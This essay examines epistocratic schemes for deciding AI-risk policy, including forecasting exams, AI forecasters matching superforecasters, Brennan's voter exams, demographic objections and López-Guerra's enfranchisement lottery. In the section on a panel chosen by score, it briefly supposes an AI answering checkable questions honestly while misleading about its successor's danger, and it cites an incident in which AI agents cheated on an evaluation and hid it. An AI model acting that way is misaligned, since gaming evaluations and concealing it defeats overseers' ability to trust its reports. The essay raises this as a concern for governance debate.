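The exam predicts accuracy on short-range questions about quantities with a history. Questions about AI catastrophe are very different, and there is reason to doubt that the skill carries over to them. Himmelstein and colleagues found that sensitivity to base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, predicts accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. There are no similar cases from which to take a base rate for AI catastrophe.

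People who forecast this way seem to have trouble predicting even the speed of AI progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, that year. He suggests that in AI, unlike in most fields, starting from historical data may work worse than reasoning from a big idea, such as the theory that more computing power reliably makes models better. He also reports the more reassuring view that all these errors amount to one large surprise.

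If Alexander's suggestion is right, the exam could favour people whose habits of thought work badly on questions about AI. Merkle and colleagues don't test this, but they call their assumption of a single proficiency "surely incorrect".

Citizens could easily accept some features of the exam. Like a forecasting score, it doesn't depend on credentials, and most of the puzzles have provable answers. The vocabulary test in the 17-minute set is harder to justify to a citizen who learned the language as an adult. People would also practise if the exam conferred power. Learning to compare 9 in 100 with 1 in 10 correctly is fairly easy and probably wouldn't make anyone much better at forecasting. The correlations come from people who had little reason to prepare, so they could be much lower among ambitious candidates.

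### AI systems as candidates

A language model can take the exam too, but it can make real forecasts on hundreds of questions at once, which tests its forecasting skill more directly.

FRI runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those of the public and superforecasters. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes its first round, in which dozens of models answered questions drawn from a set of 1,000. The best models, including GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the public's median forecast.

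In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028. According to Good Judgment, the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published that July, found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and several AI systems, including entries from xAI, Google DeepMind and the startup Cassi AI. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models.

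Half the questions on ForecastBench come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. FRI thinks the second half is in some ways a better test of judgment, because its questions are often about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on that half.

On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing power and data. The questions included the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict building data centres. The human entrants were not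 necessarily the world's best, and the competition covers only four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a superforecaster who works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen compares such results to exhibition matches, but thinks AI is now close to human performance.

Metaculus (2026) also ran a more careful comparison, a tournament from January to April 2026 that set a team of the best bots against ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means the two teams were equally accurate, the bot team averaged −1.25, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but the 2026 gap between the teams was small enough to be due to chance. A government could therefore combine several AIs and get nearly the same accuracy as a team of professionals.

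### The dispute over parity

Superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in July 2024. FRI compares them with newer AI systems, which answered different questions, by adjusting for how difficult the questions were. It admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and plans a new human round for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but randomised trials have also found that teams of forecasters do better than individuals.

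Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that a forecaster who simply repeats the price scores about 71 on FRI's scale, where always saying 50 percent scores 50. FRI's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The two that came closest to doing so were Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters' median, at 75.6.

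The superforecasters saw the market prices too, so this analysis makes both their results and those of the AI systems less impressive. It also means that results on market questions are a poor guide to how well anyone can forecast AI catastrophe. Forecasters will have no reliable market price for human extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen.

Even if AI systems have reached parity on ordinary questions, a government deciding whether to ban a training run would need to know how much the ban would lower the risk, which requires comparing the future with and without it. Alexander reports that FRI tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on normal ones. Researchers there are now testing them on a strategy game, where it is possible to reload a saved position, change a single decision,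 and see what difference it makes. Alexander also asked whether an AI could forecast better if told to assume that AI will advance quickly. FRI's experts said that an AI given this instruction just raises all its estimates without working out what would follow.

### Donahue on rule by AI

Suppose these problems disappear and an AI becomes a better judge than any person or group. Donahue (2025) calls rule by such a system "AI epistocracy" and argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it.

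Estlund's objection to invidious comparisons seems to lose much of its force when the ruler is an AI. Every citizen then has the same status, and nobody has to accept that a neighbour is wiser. The suspicion that educated people share a hidden bias would also need restating, because an AI belongs to no social class, though it may have learned biases from its training data.

Other parts of Estlund's view still seem to apply. Concluding that an AI should rule because it knows best is the expert/boss fallacy, and his acceptability requirement covers any power over people, whoever or whatever holds it. Reasonable citizens could doubt that the AI was as good as its makers claimed.

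Donahue's own objection, which he calls the Collective Moral Achievement Objection, is different because it grants that the AI makes better decisions. He argues that every form of epistocracy denies a people, as opposed to its individual members, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. For example, a country that abolishes slavery after decades of argument has achieved something together. If an AI had ordered abolition and the citizens had obeyed, the slaves would be just as free, but it would be odd for the country to take much credit.

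This is a good reason to want people to govern themselves in general, but a less convincing reason to accept a higher risk of catastrophe. Someone who expects a training run to kill everybody won't think that deciding about it collectively is worth the danger, and people can't achieve anything together if they are extinct. On the other hand, handling AI well might be one of the greatest things a people could do together. Donahue's objection also seems stronger against giving an AI general power than against letting it decide a single technical question.

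### A panel chosen by score

Donahue's argument assumes that the AI is in fact more likely to be right. A government would have only evidence of this, such as forecasting scores, and relying on scores could lead to a strange result. If it let the top five entrants in the 2026 Metaculus Cup decide on large training runs, AI systems would have three of the five votes.

The companies applying for permission could also heavily influence the panel. xAI and Google DeepMind develop some of the best forecasting systems. Independent developers often build on the big companies' models, and the bot that won the Metaculus tournament in the spring of 2026 used OpenAI's. A citizen could then ask why these companies should have power over her, so the invidious comparison would return. The EU's scientific panel excludes the staff of AI companies for much the same reason.

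Scores also measure accuracy only on questions that someone can check, and an AI with its own goals would have a strong incentive to answer those honestly. It could then give a misleading estimate of the danger from its successor, an estimate that nobody could check in time. This worry is reasonable after the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents cheated on an evaluation and hid what they had done.

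Using AI forecasts as advice is much less risky. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The forecasting startup Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* in Hürriyet Daily News. Ministers could ask several systems and some human forecasters the same question and investigate when the answers differ.

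A government that wanted a panel with real power could reserve the seats for humans, but it would then have to explain why a person should outrank an AI with a better score. It could say that it doesn't trust the AI's motives, although that would also count against people with a stake in the outcome. Or it could say that the decision belongs to those who will have to live with it, which is a good reason to exclude AI systems but also to include citizens who would fail the exam.

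## A knowledge exam for voters

Jason Brennan wants to test the whole electorate, rather than use degrees, forecasting scores or seed questions to pick out a small group with special skill. His competence principle is that nobody should have to live under the decisions of incompetent voters, and he thinks requiring people to pass an exam before they can vote is an obvious way to apply it.

A country could hold a referendum on an AI law and count only the votes of people who had passed an exam on AI. Brennan's proposal is easier to defend here than in a general election, where people vote on many subjects at once and no short exam could cover them all.

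### What Brennan would ask

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan compares the exam to a driving test. It would cover basic social science and basic facts about the candidates, and it would aim to screen out badly misinformed people, not to find the wisest. In *Finding the Epistocrats*, Kogelmann (2022) quotes Brennan's later suggestions for sources of questions. They include the American National Election Studies (a long-running academic survey of voters), the US citizenship exam, and the Advanced Placement exams in economics and political science, which American students take at the end of secondary school. The choice of source matters because most adults could probably prepare for the citizenship exam in a few evenings but not for an economics exam.

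Anyone who failed could study and try again. Brennan expects companies to sell preparation courses, as they do for university entrance tests. He would also let the exam replace the minimum voting age, so a three-year-old prodigy who passed could vote.

Brennan accepts that reasonable people could object to any exam, but he thinks the same is true of voting ages. A country that sets the age at 18 excludes some 17-year-olds who would vote better than many adults. He regards this as a real but mild injustice and thinks a good exam would be about as unjust. How unjust the exam would be depends on how strong the evidence is that it separates competent voters from incompetent ones. If that evidence were indisputable, he says, no reasonable person could object.

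*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* points out that exams differ from age limits because voters cannot stop children from growing older, but people who have passed an exam can affect how easily others learn to pass it, for example through their decisions about schools. Even without malice, those who passed can keep their advantage by doing nothing if some groups already get a worse education.

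### Extra votes and a simulated public

Other schemes would let everyone vote. Plural voting, which John Stuart Mill proposed, gives everyone at least one vote and gives more to people who seem more competent. Thomas Mulligan defends a modern version that would weight each vote by the voter's competence.

Statisticians know what the ideal weights would be in a simple case. If there are two options, equally likely to be right beforehand, and voters make independent errors, the weight of a voter who is right with probability p should be proportional to

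ln(p / (1 − p))

Someone who is right 80 percent of the time gets a weight of 1.39 and someone who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, so the first vote should count about 3.4 times as much as the second. A voter who does no better than a coin toss gets no weight. Nobody knows these probabilities for judgments about AI catastrophe, so a government would have to use a substitute such as a degree or an exam score, and the formula does not determine how many extra votes a degree is worth.

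Brennan's simulated oracle adjusts the result instead of the votes. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Everyone states a preference, takes a short test of political knowledge, and reports characteristics such as income, race and sex.
2. Statisticians estimate how preferences differ between people who share these characteristics but know different amounts.
3. They calculate what the same public would have chosen if everyone had earned a perfect score.
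4. The government carries out that choice.

Brennan reports that the political scientist Scott Althaus estimated the preferences of an "enlightened public", with the same demographic make-up as the United States but full factual knowledge, and found that they differed systematically from those of the real public. Kogelmann describes a simpler scheme, in which people who pass a test cast votes for themselves and for everyone in their demographic group who failed.

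### Three questions about AI risk

Any of these schemes needs questions with right answers. Suppose the examiners in an EU country draft three for a referendum on AI:

1. *A settled fact.* The EU's scientific panel on AI issues a formal alert about a model. Who decides what to do about it: the panel, the AI Office, the European Parliament, or the company?
2. *A technical concept.* What does "instrumental convergence" mean: that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, that rival companies' models give similar answers, or that people come to rely on the same few AI tools?
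3. *A contested judgment.* Is the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 greater than 1 percent?

The answer to question 1 is the AI Office, which anyone can confirm by reading the AI Act. LeCun and Yampolskiy would have to give the same answer. The answer also matters for the vote, because someone who thinks the panel can already ban dangerous models may see less need for a new law.

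Question 2 also has one right answer, the first, and a sceptic can choose it without believing that AI systems will behave this way, so marking it doesn't favour either side. Including the question may still favour worried researchers, because they are more likely to know the term. The surveys of AI researchers raised the same syllabus problem.

The examiners could not mark question 3 without taking a side. If they count yes as correct, LeCun fails, and if they count no as correct, Yampolskiy and Bengio fail. They could instead ask what probability the median AI researcher gave in 2023. However, the median depended on the wording of the survey question, and a voter who remembered the figure would know what researchers believe but not whether they are right.

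### Gibbons's minimal epistocracy

The philosopher Julian Reiss raises a similar objection to epistocracy in general. He argues that social science contains no uncontroversial facts, so nobody can identify the voters who know more of them. Economists disagree even about free trade, partly because they have different values and partly because a generalisation that holds in one place or period may fail in another. Many claims about AI are similarly limited, since a finding about this year's models may not hold for next year's.

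Gibbons (2021), in *Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy*, replies that an exam could leave out social science and test only basic political facts, such as what institutions do, what candidates propose, which laws exist and how the government spends money. Experts don't dispute these facts and anyone can look them up. They matter because a voter who doesn't know who passed a law may punish the wrong party, and one who doesn't know what a candidate proposes may vote for something she opposes. These are mistakes by the voter's own standards, so correcting them doesn't require her to accept anyone else's. In what Gibbons calls a minimal epistocracy, people who know such facts get more power. The system could use a pass mark, extra votes or a simulated oracle.

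This is a good reply to Reiss. Question 1 is the kind of question Gibbons has in mind, and question 2 comes close. But Gibbons says he takes no position on whether people who know the basic facts make better decisions, and there is particular reason to doubt that they do when the decisions are about AI. The undisputed facts are mostly about laws, institutions and past events, whereas people who disagree about catastrophe mostly disagree about how future systems will behave. Someone can know which office handles an alert and have no idea whether the alert is justified. The harder examiners try to make their questions fair, the less the exam will test people's ability to judge the danger.

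### A strict law and two groups of voters

Even an exam with fair questions changes who votes. Suppose the referendum is about a law forbidding large training runs without a licence, and the public consists of two groups, A and B. Group B might contain more graduates or more people who work with computers. All the figures are invented.

| | Share of the public | Share who pass the exam | Support among those who pass | Support among the rest |
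|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 30% | 65% | 50% |
| Group B | 40% | 50% | 35% | 60% |

If everyone votes, support for the law is

0.6 × (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.5) + 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.517

and it passes with 51.7 percent.

If only those who pass the exam can vote, 38 of every 100 citizens qualify, 18 from Group A and 20 from Group B. Of these, 11.7 from Group A and 7 from Group B support the law. That is 18.7 out of 38, or 49.2 percent, so the law fails.

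The simulated oracle assumes that, with full knowledge, each group would vote as its passers do now. Support is then

0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.53

and the law passes with 53 percent, a larger margin than under universal suffrage.

The exam and the oracle are both meant to show what informed people think, but they give opposite results. Besides removing uninformed votes, the exam raises Group B's share of the vote from 40 to 53 percent, because its members pass more often. The oracle keeps each group at its real size.

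Plural voting falls between universal suffrage and the exam. If everyone has one vote and each person who passes has k extra votes, support is

(51.7 + 18.7k) / (100 + 38k)

If people who pass get one extra vote each, support for the law is 51.0 percent. They would need six extra votes each to defeat the law, so a modest scheme of plural voting would rarely change a result unless the vote was already close.

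### The demographic objection

Brennan accepts that the people who passed an exam he designed would probably be disproportionately white, well-off, educated, employed men. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), he notes that on surveys of political knowledge in the United States, white people tend to score higher than Black people, the rich higher than the poor, employed people higher than unemployed people, and men higher than women.

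In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund (2003) raised the best-known objection to this kind of selection, which is that a hidden bias among educated people may outweigh the benefit of their education. Correcting for race and class wouldn't fully answer this objection, because the educated members of every group might still share the bias.

Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, restate the objection as a point about causes and correlations. Statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) reduce people's risk of heart disease, but people who take them don't necessarily have a lower risk than other people, since doctors prescribe them to patients whose risk is already high. Similarly, knowledge can make each person vote better even if knowledgeable people vote worse on average than others, because whatever led them to acquire it may also affect how they vote.

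Slightly different figures for the two groups show how this can happen. Suppose the strict law is the right choice, and that learning the facts makes everyone 3 percentage points more likely to support it. In Group A, 65 percent of those who pass the exam support the law, compared with 62 percent of those who fail. In Group B, the figures are 35 and 32 percent. In both groups, those who pass are more likely to support the right choice. But across the whole public, only 49.2 percent of those who pass support the law, compared with 52.3 percent of those who fail. This is because Group B makes up more than half of those who pass and only a third of those who fail. The law would pass with 51.1 percent of the vote under universal suffrage, but would be defeated if only those who passed the exam could vote.

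This can happen even if the voters who pass aren't prejudiced or selfish. Ingham and Wiens point out that people who fail may be right for reasons unrelated to the merits of the question. Many people in Group A might distrust technology companies, for example. If the law is right, their distrust leads them to vote correctly, and an exam that excludes them makes the outcome worse. If the law is wrong, excluding them makes the outcome better. Ingham and Wiens claim that epistocrats have given no reason to expect better decisions from an exam, because nobody can compare an exam with universal suffrage without first knowing which votes are correct. They don't claim that universal suffrage would produce better decisions.

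They think this still allows relying on experts for some decisions. People who know enough to choose between two bridge designs may differ from the public in class or income, but these differences probably don't affect their choice. A committee can also exclude engineers with a financial interest in either design. A law on AI is a harder case because people who know a lot about AI are more likely to work with it, enjoy it or fear it, and each of these could affect their vote whether or not it improves their judgment.

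### Brennan's replies

Brennan argues that unequal pass rates would not make the exam itself unjust. A country that requires surgeons to have medical degrees will have few surgeons from groups that lack good schools, but he says the injustice is in the schooling, not the requirement. This is a reasonable defence of requiring medical degrees, because patients from every group benefit from competent surgeons. It would be an equally good defence of the exam if the exam produced better laws for everybody, which Estlund doubts, as do Ingham and Wiens.

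In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, Brennan also responds to the worry that a system favouring advantaged groups would harm disadvantaged ones. He argues that this worry depends on questionable empirical assumptions, mainly that people vote selfishly, and that some forms of epistocracy avoid the problem altogether. He cites studies showing that voters mostly support what they think is good for the country, so an electorate of well-off people would not simply vote itself benefits.

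Kogelmann found that the studies Brennan cites support a weaker claim than his. Several are about opinions, not votes. Some do show that self-interest explains little, but in these party loyalty, ideology or racial prejudice explains more. In one study, racial intolerance and conservatism best explained white people's opposition to busing, the practice of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to end segregation. Voters with these motives are unselfish in Brennan's sense, but that should not reassure the people they exclude.

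Brennan's reply has some force when the danger from AI is extinction, since rich and poor would die together and nobody has a selfish reason to want that. But the burdens of a strict law and the benefits of the technology could both fall unevenly. Unselfish voters can also make correlated mistakes. The members of Group B who pass might sincerely believe that the law would delay new medicines.

Brennan thinks that the simulated oracle avoids the objection because it gives every group its proper weight. Ingham and Wiens reply that it can correct only for characteristics that the survey records. Suppose that in Group A, people who already fear AI are the ones who read about it, and reading doesn't change their minds. In Group B, learning the facts does reduce support for the law. If the whole public learned the facts, Group A would support the law at 54.5 percent, as it does now, and Group B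 at 35 percent. Total support would be 46.7 percent. The oracle's estimate would still be 53 percent, so the law would pass even though an informed public would reject it. The survey answers would be the same whether or not reading changed minds in Group A, so the statisticians could not tell from them which was true.

López-Guerra's lottery, which Brennan also considers immune to the objection, tries to avoid this by teaching a random sample of citizens.

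*Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* argues that the reasoning behind the demographic objection applies more widely. Universal suffrage has a version of the problem, because some groups vote more than others. Kogelmann reports that 70.9 percent of eligible white voters cast a ballot in the 2020 American election, compared with 58.4 percent of other eligible voters. He thinks an exam would be worse, because politicians know that people who stayed at home can still vote next time, whereas people who have failed an exam are much less of a threat to them.

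### Good will and accountability

An exam can measure only some of what Brennan wants from voters. He compares electorates to juries, and he objects to immoral and corrupt juries as well as ignorant ones. Kogelmann concludes that a competent voter needs the ability to reason well, knowledge of current events, knowledge of social science, moral knowledge, and the motivation to act on that moral knowledge. Examiners can test the first three fairly easily. They can test moral knowledge indirectly, by asking candidates to apply ethical theories to cases. But a question such as "Do you always try to act justly?" cannot test that motivation, because dishonest people will say yes.

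A government could look for some behaviour that usually goes with good motives, such as volunteering. Kogelmann argues that this link would weaken if volunteering earned people the right to vote, because those who wanted to vote for other reasons would start volunteering too. He doesn't think the small effect of a single vote would deter them, since many people vote to express support for their side, much as sports fans spend time and money on a team that would play the same without them.

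In the AI referendum, an exam could not distinguish between someone who opposes the law because she thinks the danger is small and someone who thinks the danger is large but opposes the law because she owns shares in an AI company. Universal suffrage can't either, so epistocrats could say that an exam at least removes ignorant voters, even if it leaves the selfish ones. Kogelmann responds by comparing two cars, one with five faults that could kill the driver and one with two. The second is safer only if its two faults cause fewer accidents than the other car's five. Likewise, an exam could make decisions worse if the people who pass it were more often badly motivated than those who fail. Kogelmann has no evidence that they are, and he says the question is still open.

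Brennan has also proposed an "epistocratic council" whose members would have to pass a much harder exam and could veto laws but not make them. In *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, Vandamme (2019) considers it the most plausible alternative to ordinary democracy, partly because all citizens could vote on what the exam should cover. That would make it hard to complain that a hidden elite had chosen the syllabus. But bad motives would do more damage on such a small body, and the council would not have to answer to voters. Vandamme thinks that equal votes and regular elections make biased decisions less likely, though far from impossible, because politicians who ignore a group risk losing its support.

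If training runs are legal until someone forbids them, a council that could only veto laws would also give sceptics of AI risk more power than worried experts, because it could strike down any restriction but could not impose one.

### Knowledgeable partisans

Political psychologists have found that people who know more about politics tend to be more partisan. In experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, better-informed people were more likely to seek out arguments for what they already believed and to spend time looking for flaws in opposing arguments. Critics of epistocracy conclude that an exam would give power to people who reason badly about politics.

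Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, gives several reasons for caution about this evidence. The studies used short general knowledge tests. Taber and Lodge asked 17 questions and counted the upper half of participants as knowledgeable, and an Italian study asked only three. People who could pass a demanding exam may be different, and there is some evidence that the best-informed citizens resist partisan pressure better than the moderately informed. Less-informed people are also biased, since Taber and Lodge found that their views were just as extreme. Gibbons also argues that knowledge probably doesn't cause the bias. People who care strongly about politics both learn more and defend their opinions harder.

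This last point does little to defend an exam. An exam selects people who know the facts, whatever led them to learn, so a correlation between knowledge and partisanship is enough to cause trouble, as Gibbons acknowledges. He also concedes that the findings might count against an undemanding exam on general political knowledge, the kind his own minimal epistocracy could use. The questions easiest to defend as fair are therefore the most likely to favour partisans.

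Gibbons suggests adding tests of rationality, so that only people who are both informed and reasonable gain power. For the AI referendum, an examiner could show each candidate several tables of evidence, some supporting regulation and some opposing it, and check whether she made more mistakes when she disliked the conclusion. This would be a better test than asking people whether they are open-minded, although candidates could learn to be careful only during the exam.

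### Does the exam match the decision?

Brennan himself gives an example of a mismatch, an election in which one candidate would help the economy but undermine civil liberties, and the other would protect civil liberties but cause a recession. A voter who fails the economics questions might reasonably think economics doesn't matter in this election. Brennan also imagines Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but votes as her clever and reasonable sister does. Sally may be a competent voter, but no exam could easily detect that.

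Sally's method may be a sensible way to vote on AI. A citizen who knows that she can't judge the risk and follows someone she has good reason to trust might do better than one who has memorised the vocabulary and trusts her own judgment, but the exam would admit only the second. It is not yet known whether people who passed an exam on AI would judge the risk of catastrophe any better. The tournament results offer little reason to expect it, because accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to people's views of the long-range risk.

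Méndez (2021) argues in *An Epistemic Problem for Epistocracy* that voters need to know which ways of carrying out a policy people would find acceptable, as well as what the policy contains. Those who passed an exam would be a fairly uniform elite and would know little about what everyone else preferred. A government could reduce the danger from AI by licensing companies, making them pay for the harm they cause, or restricting what the public can do with their products. An electorate of well-paid professionals might choose to restrict public use without realising how many people with disabilities depend on those products every day.

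Gibbons replies in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* that this may not be a problem for some forms of epistocracy, such as the simulated oracle, which starts from everyone's preferences. But he agrees that a fuller kind of competence would be much harder to test than factual knowledge, and that the risk of abuse may outweigh the benefits of epistocracy.

### Literacy tests in the American South

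In the decades after the Civil War, southern US states introduced literacy tests for voters, along with poll taxes and other obstacles, to stop Black men from voting. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 required voters to be literate or own property, but exempted men who could have voted at the start of 1867, and their sons and grandsons, almost all of whom were white. The state had more than 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904.

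Local officials had wide discretion in running the tests. Some states required applicants to explain a passage of the state constitution, and the official decided whether the explanation was good enough. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the US Supreme Court noted that officials had often excused white applicants from the tests, given them easy versions or helped them with the answers. In Mississippi, about 7 percent of Black adults and 70 percent of white adults were registered by the mid-1960s.

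The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the tests in most of the Deep South and sent federal officials to register voters. By 1967, about 60 percent of Black adults in Mississippi had registered. The tests were not the only reason the earlier figure was so low, because many Black people had not applied for fear of losing their jobs or their lives. Congress extended the ban on the tests to the whole country in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975.

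Brennan argues that some exclusions being unjust doesn't make all of them unjust. Forbidding atheists to drive would be unjust, but this doesn't make driving tests unjust. The southern tests were deliberate fraud, and much of the fraud depended on officials' discretion. A multiple-choice exam that everyone took and a machine marked would remove most of that discretion. The history of those tests therefore doesn't show that a fair exam is impossible.

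But honest marking would not have made the southern tests fair. In *Gaston County v. United States* (1969), a North Carolina county wanted to bring back its literacy test and said it would apply it impartially. The Supreme Court refused because the county had given Black children worse schools for decades, and even an impartial test would have continued the effects of that discrimination. Critics had foreseen this danger soon after the abolition of slavery. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* quotes a legislator who warned that a state could require education for voting and then leave the formerly enslaved population uneducated.

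This part of the record does count against a fairly run exam on AI, though less heavily. People with better schools and office jobs would find it easier to learn about AI, and those who failed would have less power to demand better schools. They would also lose the usual way to get rid of a bad exam, which is to vote against the people who run it.

Brennan accepts that a ruling party could use an exam to exclude its opponents, or that interest groups could fight for control of the agency in charge. AI companies would have an obvious reason to seek that control. He hopes citizens would watch the exam closely, since they get angry about attempts to stop people voting, and he suggests trying it first in a single state with little corruption, such as New Hampshire. A trial would show who failed and whether officials behaved honestly, and after some years it might show whether the state's schools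 and finances had improved. It could not show whether the voters who passed were better judges of AI catastrophe, because a catastrophe would be very unlikely during the trial, however well or badly they voted.

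## The enfranchisement lottery

Whoever writes the questions for a voter competence exam can affect who gets to vote. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra proposes an alternative he calls the enfranchisement lottery, which would produce informed voters without an exam by choosing citizens at random and then teaching them.

### A draw, then a course

Before each election, the enfranchisement lottery selects a random sample of the people who could vote under universal suffrage and excludes everybody else. The people selected are "pre-voters", who must complete a course on the choices they will face before they can vote. For example, they might meet in small groups, like juries, to learn about the candidates. In *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery*, López-Guerra leaves the size of the sample, the length of the course and the pay open. He wants readers to compare the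 best feasible version of the lottery with the best feasible versions of its rivals.

The philosopher Gary Gutting has described a more concrete version, which the legal scholar Ilya Somin quotes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can an "enfranchisement lottery" solve the problem of political ignorance?* Several thousand randomly chosen voters would spend a week or two in seclusion before the election. They would listen to the candidates debate, question experts on the main issues, and then vote on everyone's behalf. The proceedings would be televised.

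Suppose a government used this method for the law in the last section, which would forbid large training runs without a licence. It would draw 500 citizens by lot, teach them about AI for a week, and let them decide.

The scheme does not rank citizens. Those whom the lottery passes over have no official result to resent, as they would if they had failed an exam. When Estlund's excluded citizen asks "why them and not me?", the answer is chance, which insults nobody. The people in the sample do not count as wiser either, since López-Guerra assumes that nobody is ready to vote before the course. *Una alternativa al sufragio universal* compares them to jurors, who cannot know before the trial whether the defendant is guilty, however clever they are.

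### From second best to undefeated

In *The enfranchisement lottery*, López-Guerra (2011) compared the lottery with universal suffrage by their likely consequences alone. He expected the lottery to produce better-informed voters and better results. But he thought people were more likely to see elections as fair under universal suffrage, which matters for political stability, and he initially judged universal suffrage better on balance.

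He explained his worry in comments on Equality by Lot's *The Enfranchisement Lottery*, a post about his paper. After a close election, officials can recount the votes as often as they like, but they can't recount a draw. They could hold a new draw and a new election, but the losers could make the same accusation, and few people would have the training to check the machinery. He added that his verdict was tentative because nobody had tried the scheme. The blogger thought he was too pessimistic, since more Americans voted for Al Gore than for George W. Bush in 2000 and there was no uprising when Bush became president.

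In the 2016 Spanish article, López-Guerra limits his claim to countries with the rule of law and high trust in public institutions. He thinks fear of unrest after the vote would be an implausible reason to reject the lottery in Sweden, for example. Even an honest draw needs care to avoid accidental bias. During the Vietnam War, an American court found that the draft lottery had been more likely to select men born in certain months, but it let the results stand because the pattern was an accident. Such an accident would matter much more in a lottery for voters, since it could change who wins the election.

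By 2021, López-Guerra called the lottery "undefeated", at least in the places that suit it best. He means that the available evidence doesn't show universal suffrage or the epistocratic voting schemes he considers (competence exams and the simulated oracle) to be clearly better. This is a modest claim, because nobody has tried the lottery, so it has had no chance to fail.

A vote on AI would put unusual strain on public trust. People who expect AI to kill them would have a strong motive to call the draw rigged if the 500 rejected the licensing law, and so would companies that had spent billions of dollars on data centres if it passed.

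### Three defences of universal suffrage

Some philosophers, including Niko Kolodny, think a society with superiors and inferiors is bad in itself, even if the superiors treat everyone well. On this view, citizens need equal control over political decisions to be equals. In reply, López-Guerra imagines a country that regularly picks some citizens at random to live like billionaires for 24 hours. He doubts that anybody would look up to them, since they are ordinary again the next day and anyone might be picked next time. He admits that, unlike the billionaires, voters in his scheme make choices with lasting effects. But a citizen who was left out can still tell a voter that she could have been picked instead, and might be next time.

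In a large country, the second half of this reply is weaker than it sounds. If a lottery picks 1,000 voters from 100 million citizens, each citizen has one chance in 100,000. Over twenty elections, that comes to one chance in 5,000, so almost no one would ever vote. A larger sample would help, and López-Guerra allows for tens or hundreds of thousands of voters. But if the voters allow a training run that ends in catastrophe, no one will get another chance to be picked.

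The second defence comes from Melissa Schwartzberg, who thinks counting everyone's vote equally shows respect for each person's capacity to judge. López-Guerra replies that people can respect this capacity without assuming anybody has already used it. It would be insulting to tell someone that she could never understand an issue however hard she studied, but the lottery relies on ordinary people being able to learn.

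This may not satisfy citizens who have already studied the issue. Flanders, in *Democracy and Disenfranchisement*, a review of López-Guerra's 2014 book, imagines a person who is as well informed as the voters will be after their course and asks why she can't vote too. López-Guerra answers, in the Spanish article, that nobody can be well enough informed before the candidates have set out their plans and answered questions about them. That is plausible for an election but less so for a referendum on a published law. An AI researcher who read the law in an evening might well know more than the 500 ever will and still have no vote.

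A third group of theorists values voting because everybody does it together. Emilee Chapman sees elections as special moments that make the equal authority of all citizens visible. López-Guerra thinks this begs the question, since it assumes that a society ought to display equality by giving everybody a vote. John Stuart Mill argued, more practically, that people with nothing to do for their country stop caring about it. If so, citizens without a vote might stop watching their government, and officials could get away with more. López-Guerra knows of no evidence for this and suggests that people who can't count on voting might even protest and campaign more, though there seems to be no evidence for that either. The question would matter for AI, because a licensing law does little good if nobody notices when officials stop enforcing it.

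### An equal chance is not an equal vote

Supporters of democracy can also object that equality of chances is the wrong kind of equality. *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition* argues that López-Guerra's lottery conflicts with rule by the people, understood as equally valuable and fully participating members of a self-governing community. The philosopher Lachlan Umbers defends universal suffrage and majority rule against several kinds of lottery, including lotteries for the right to vote, in a 2018 paper (abstract reprinted in Equality by Lot, 2019).

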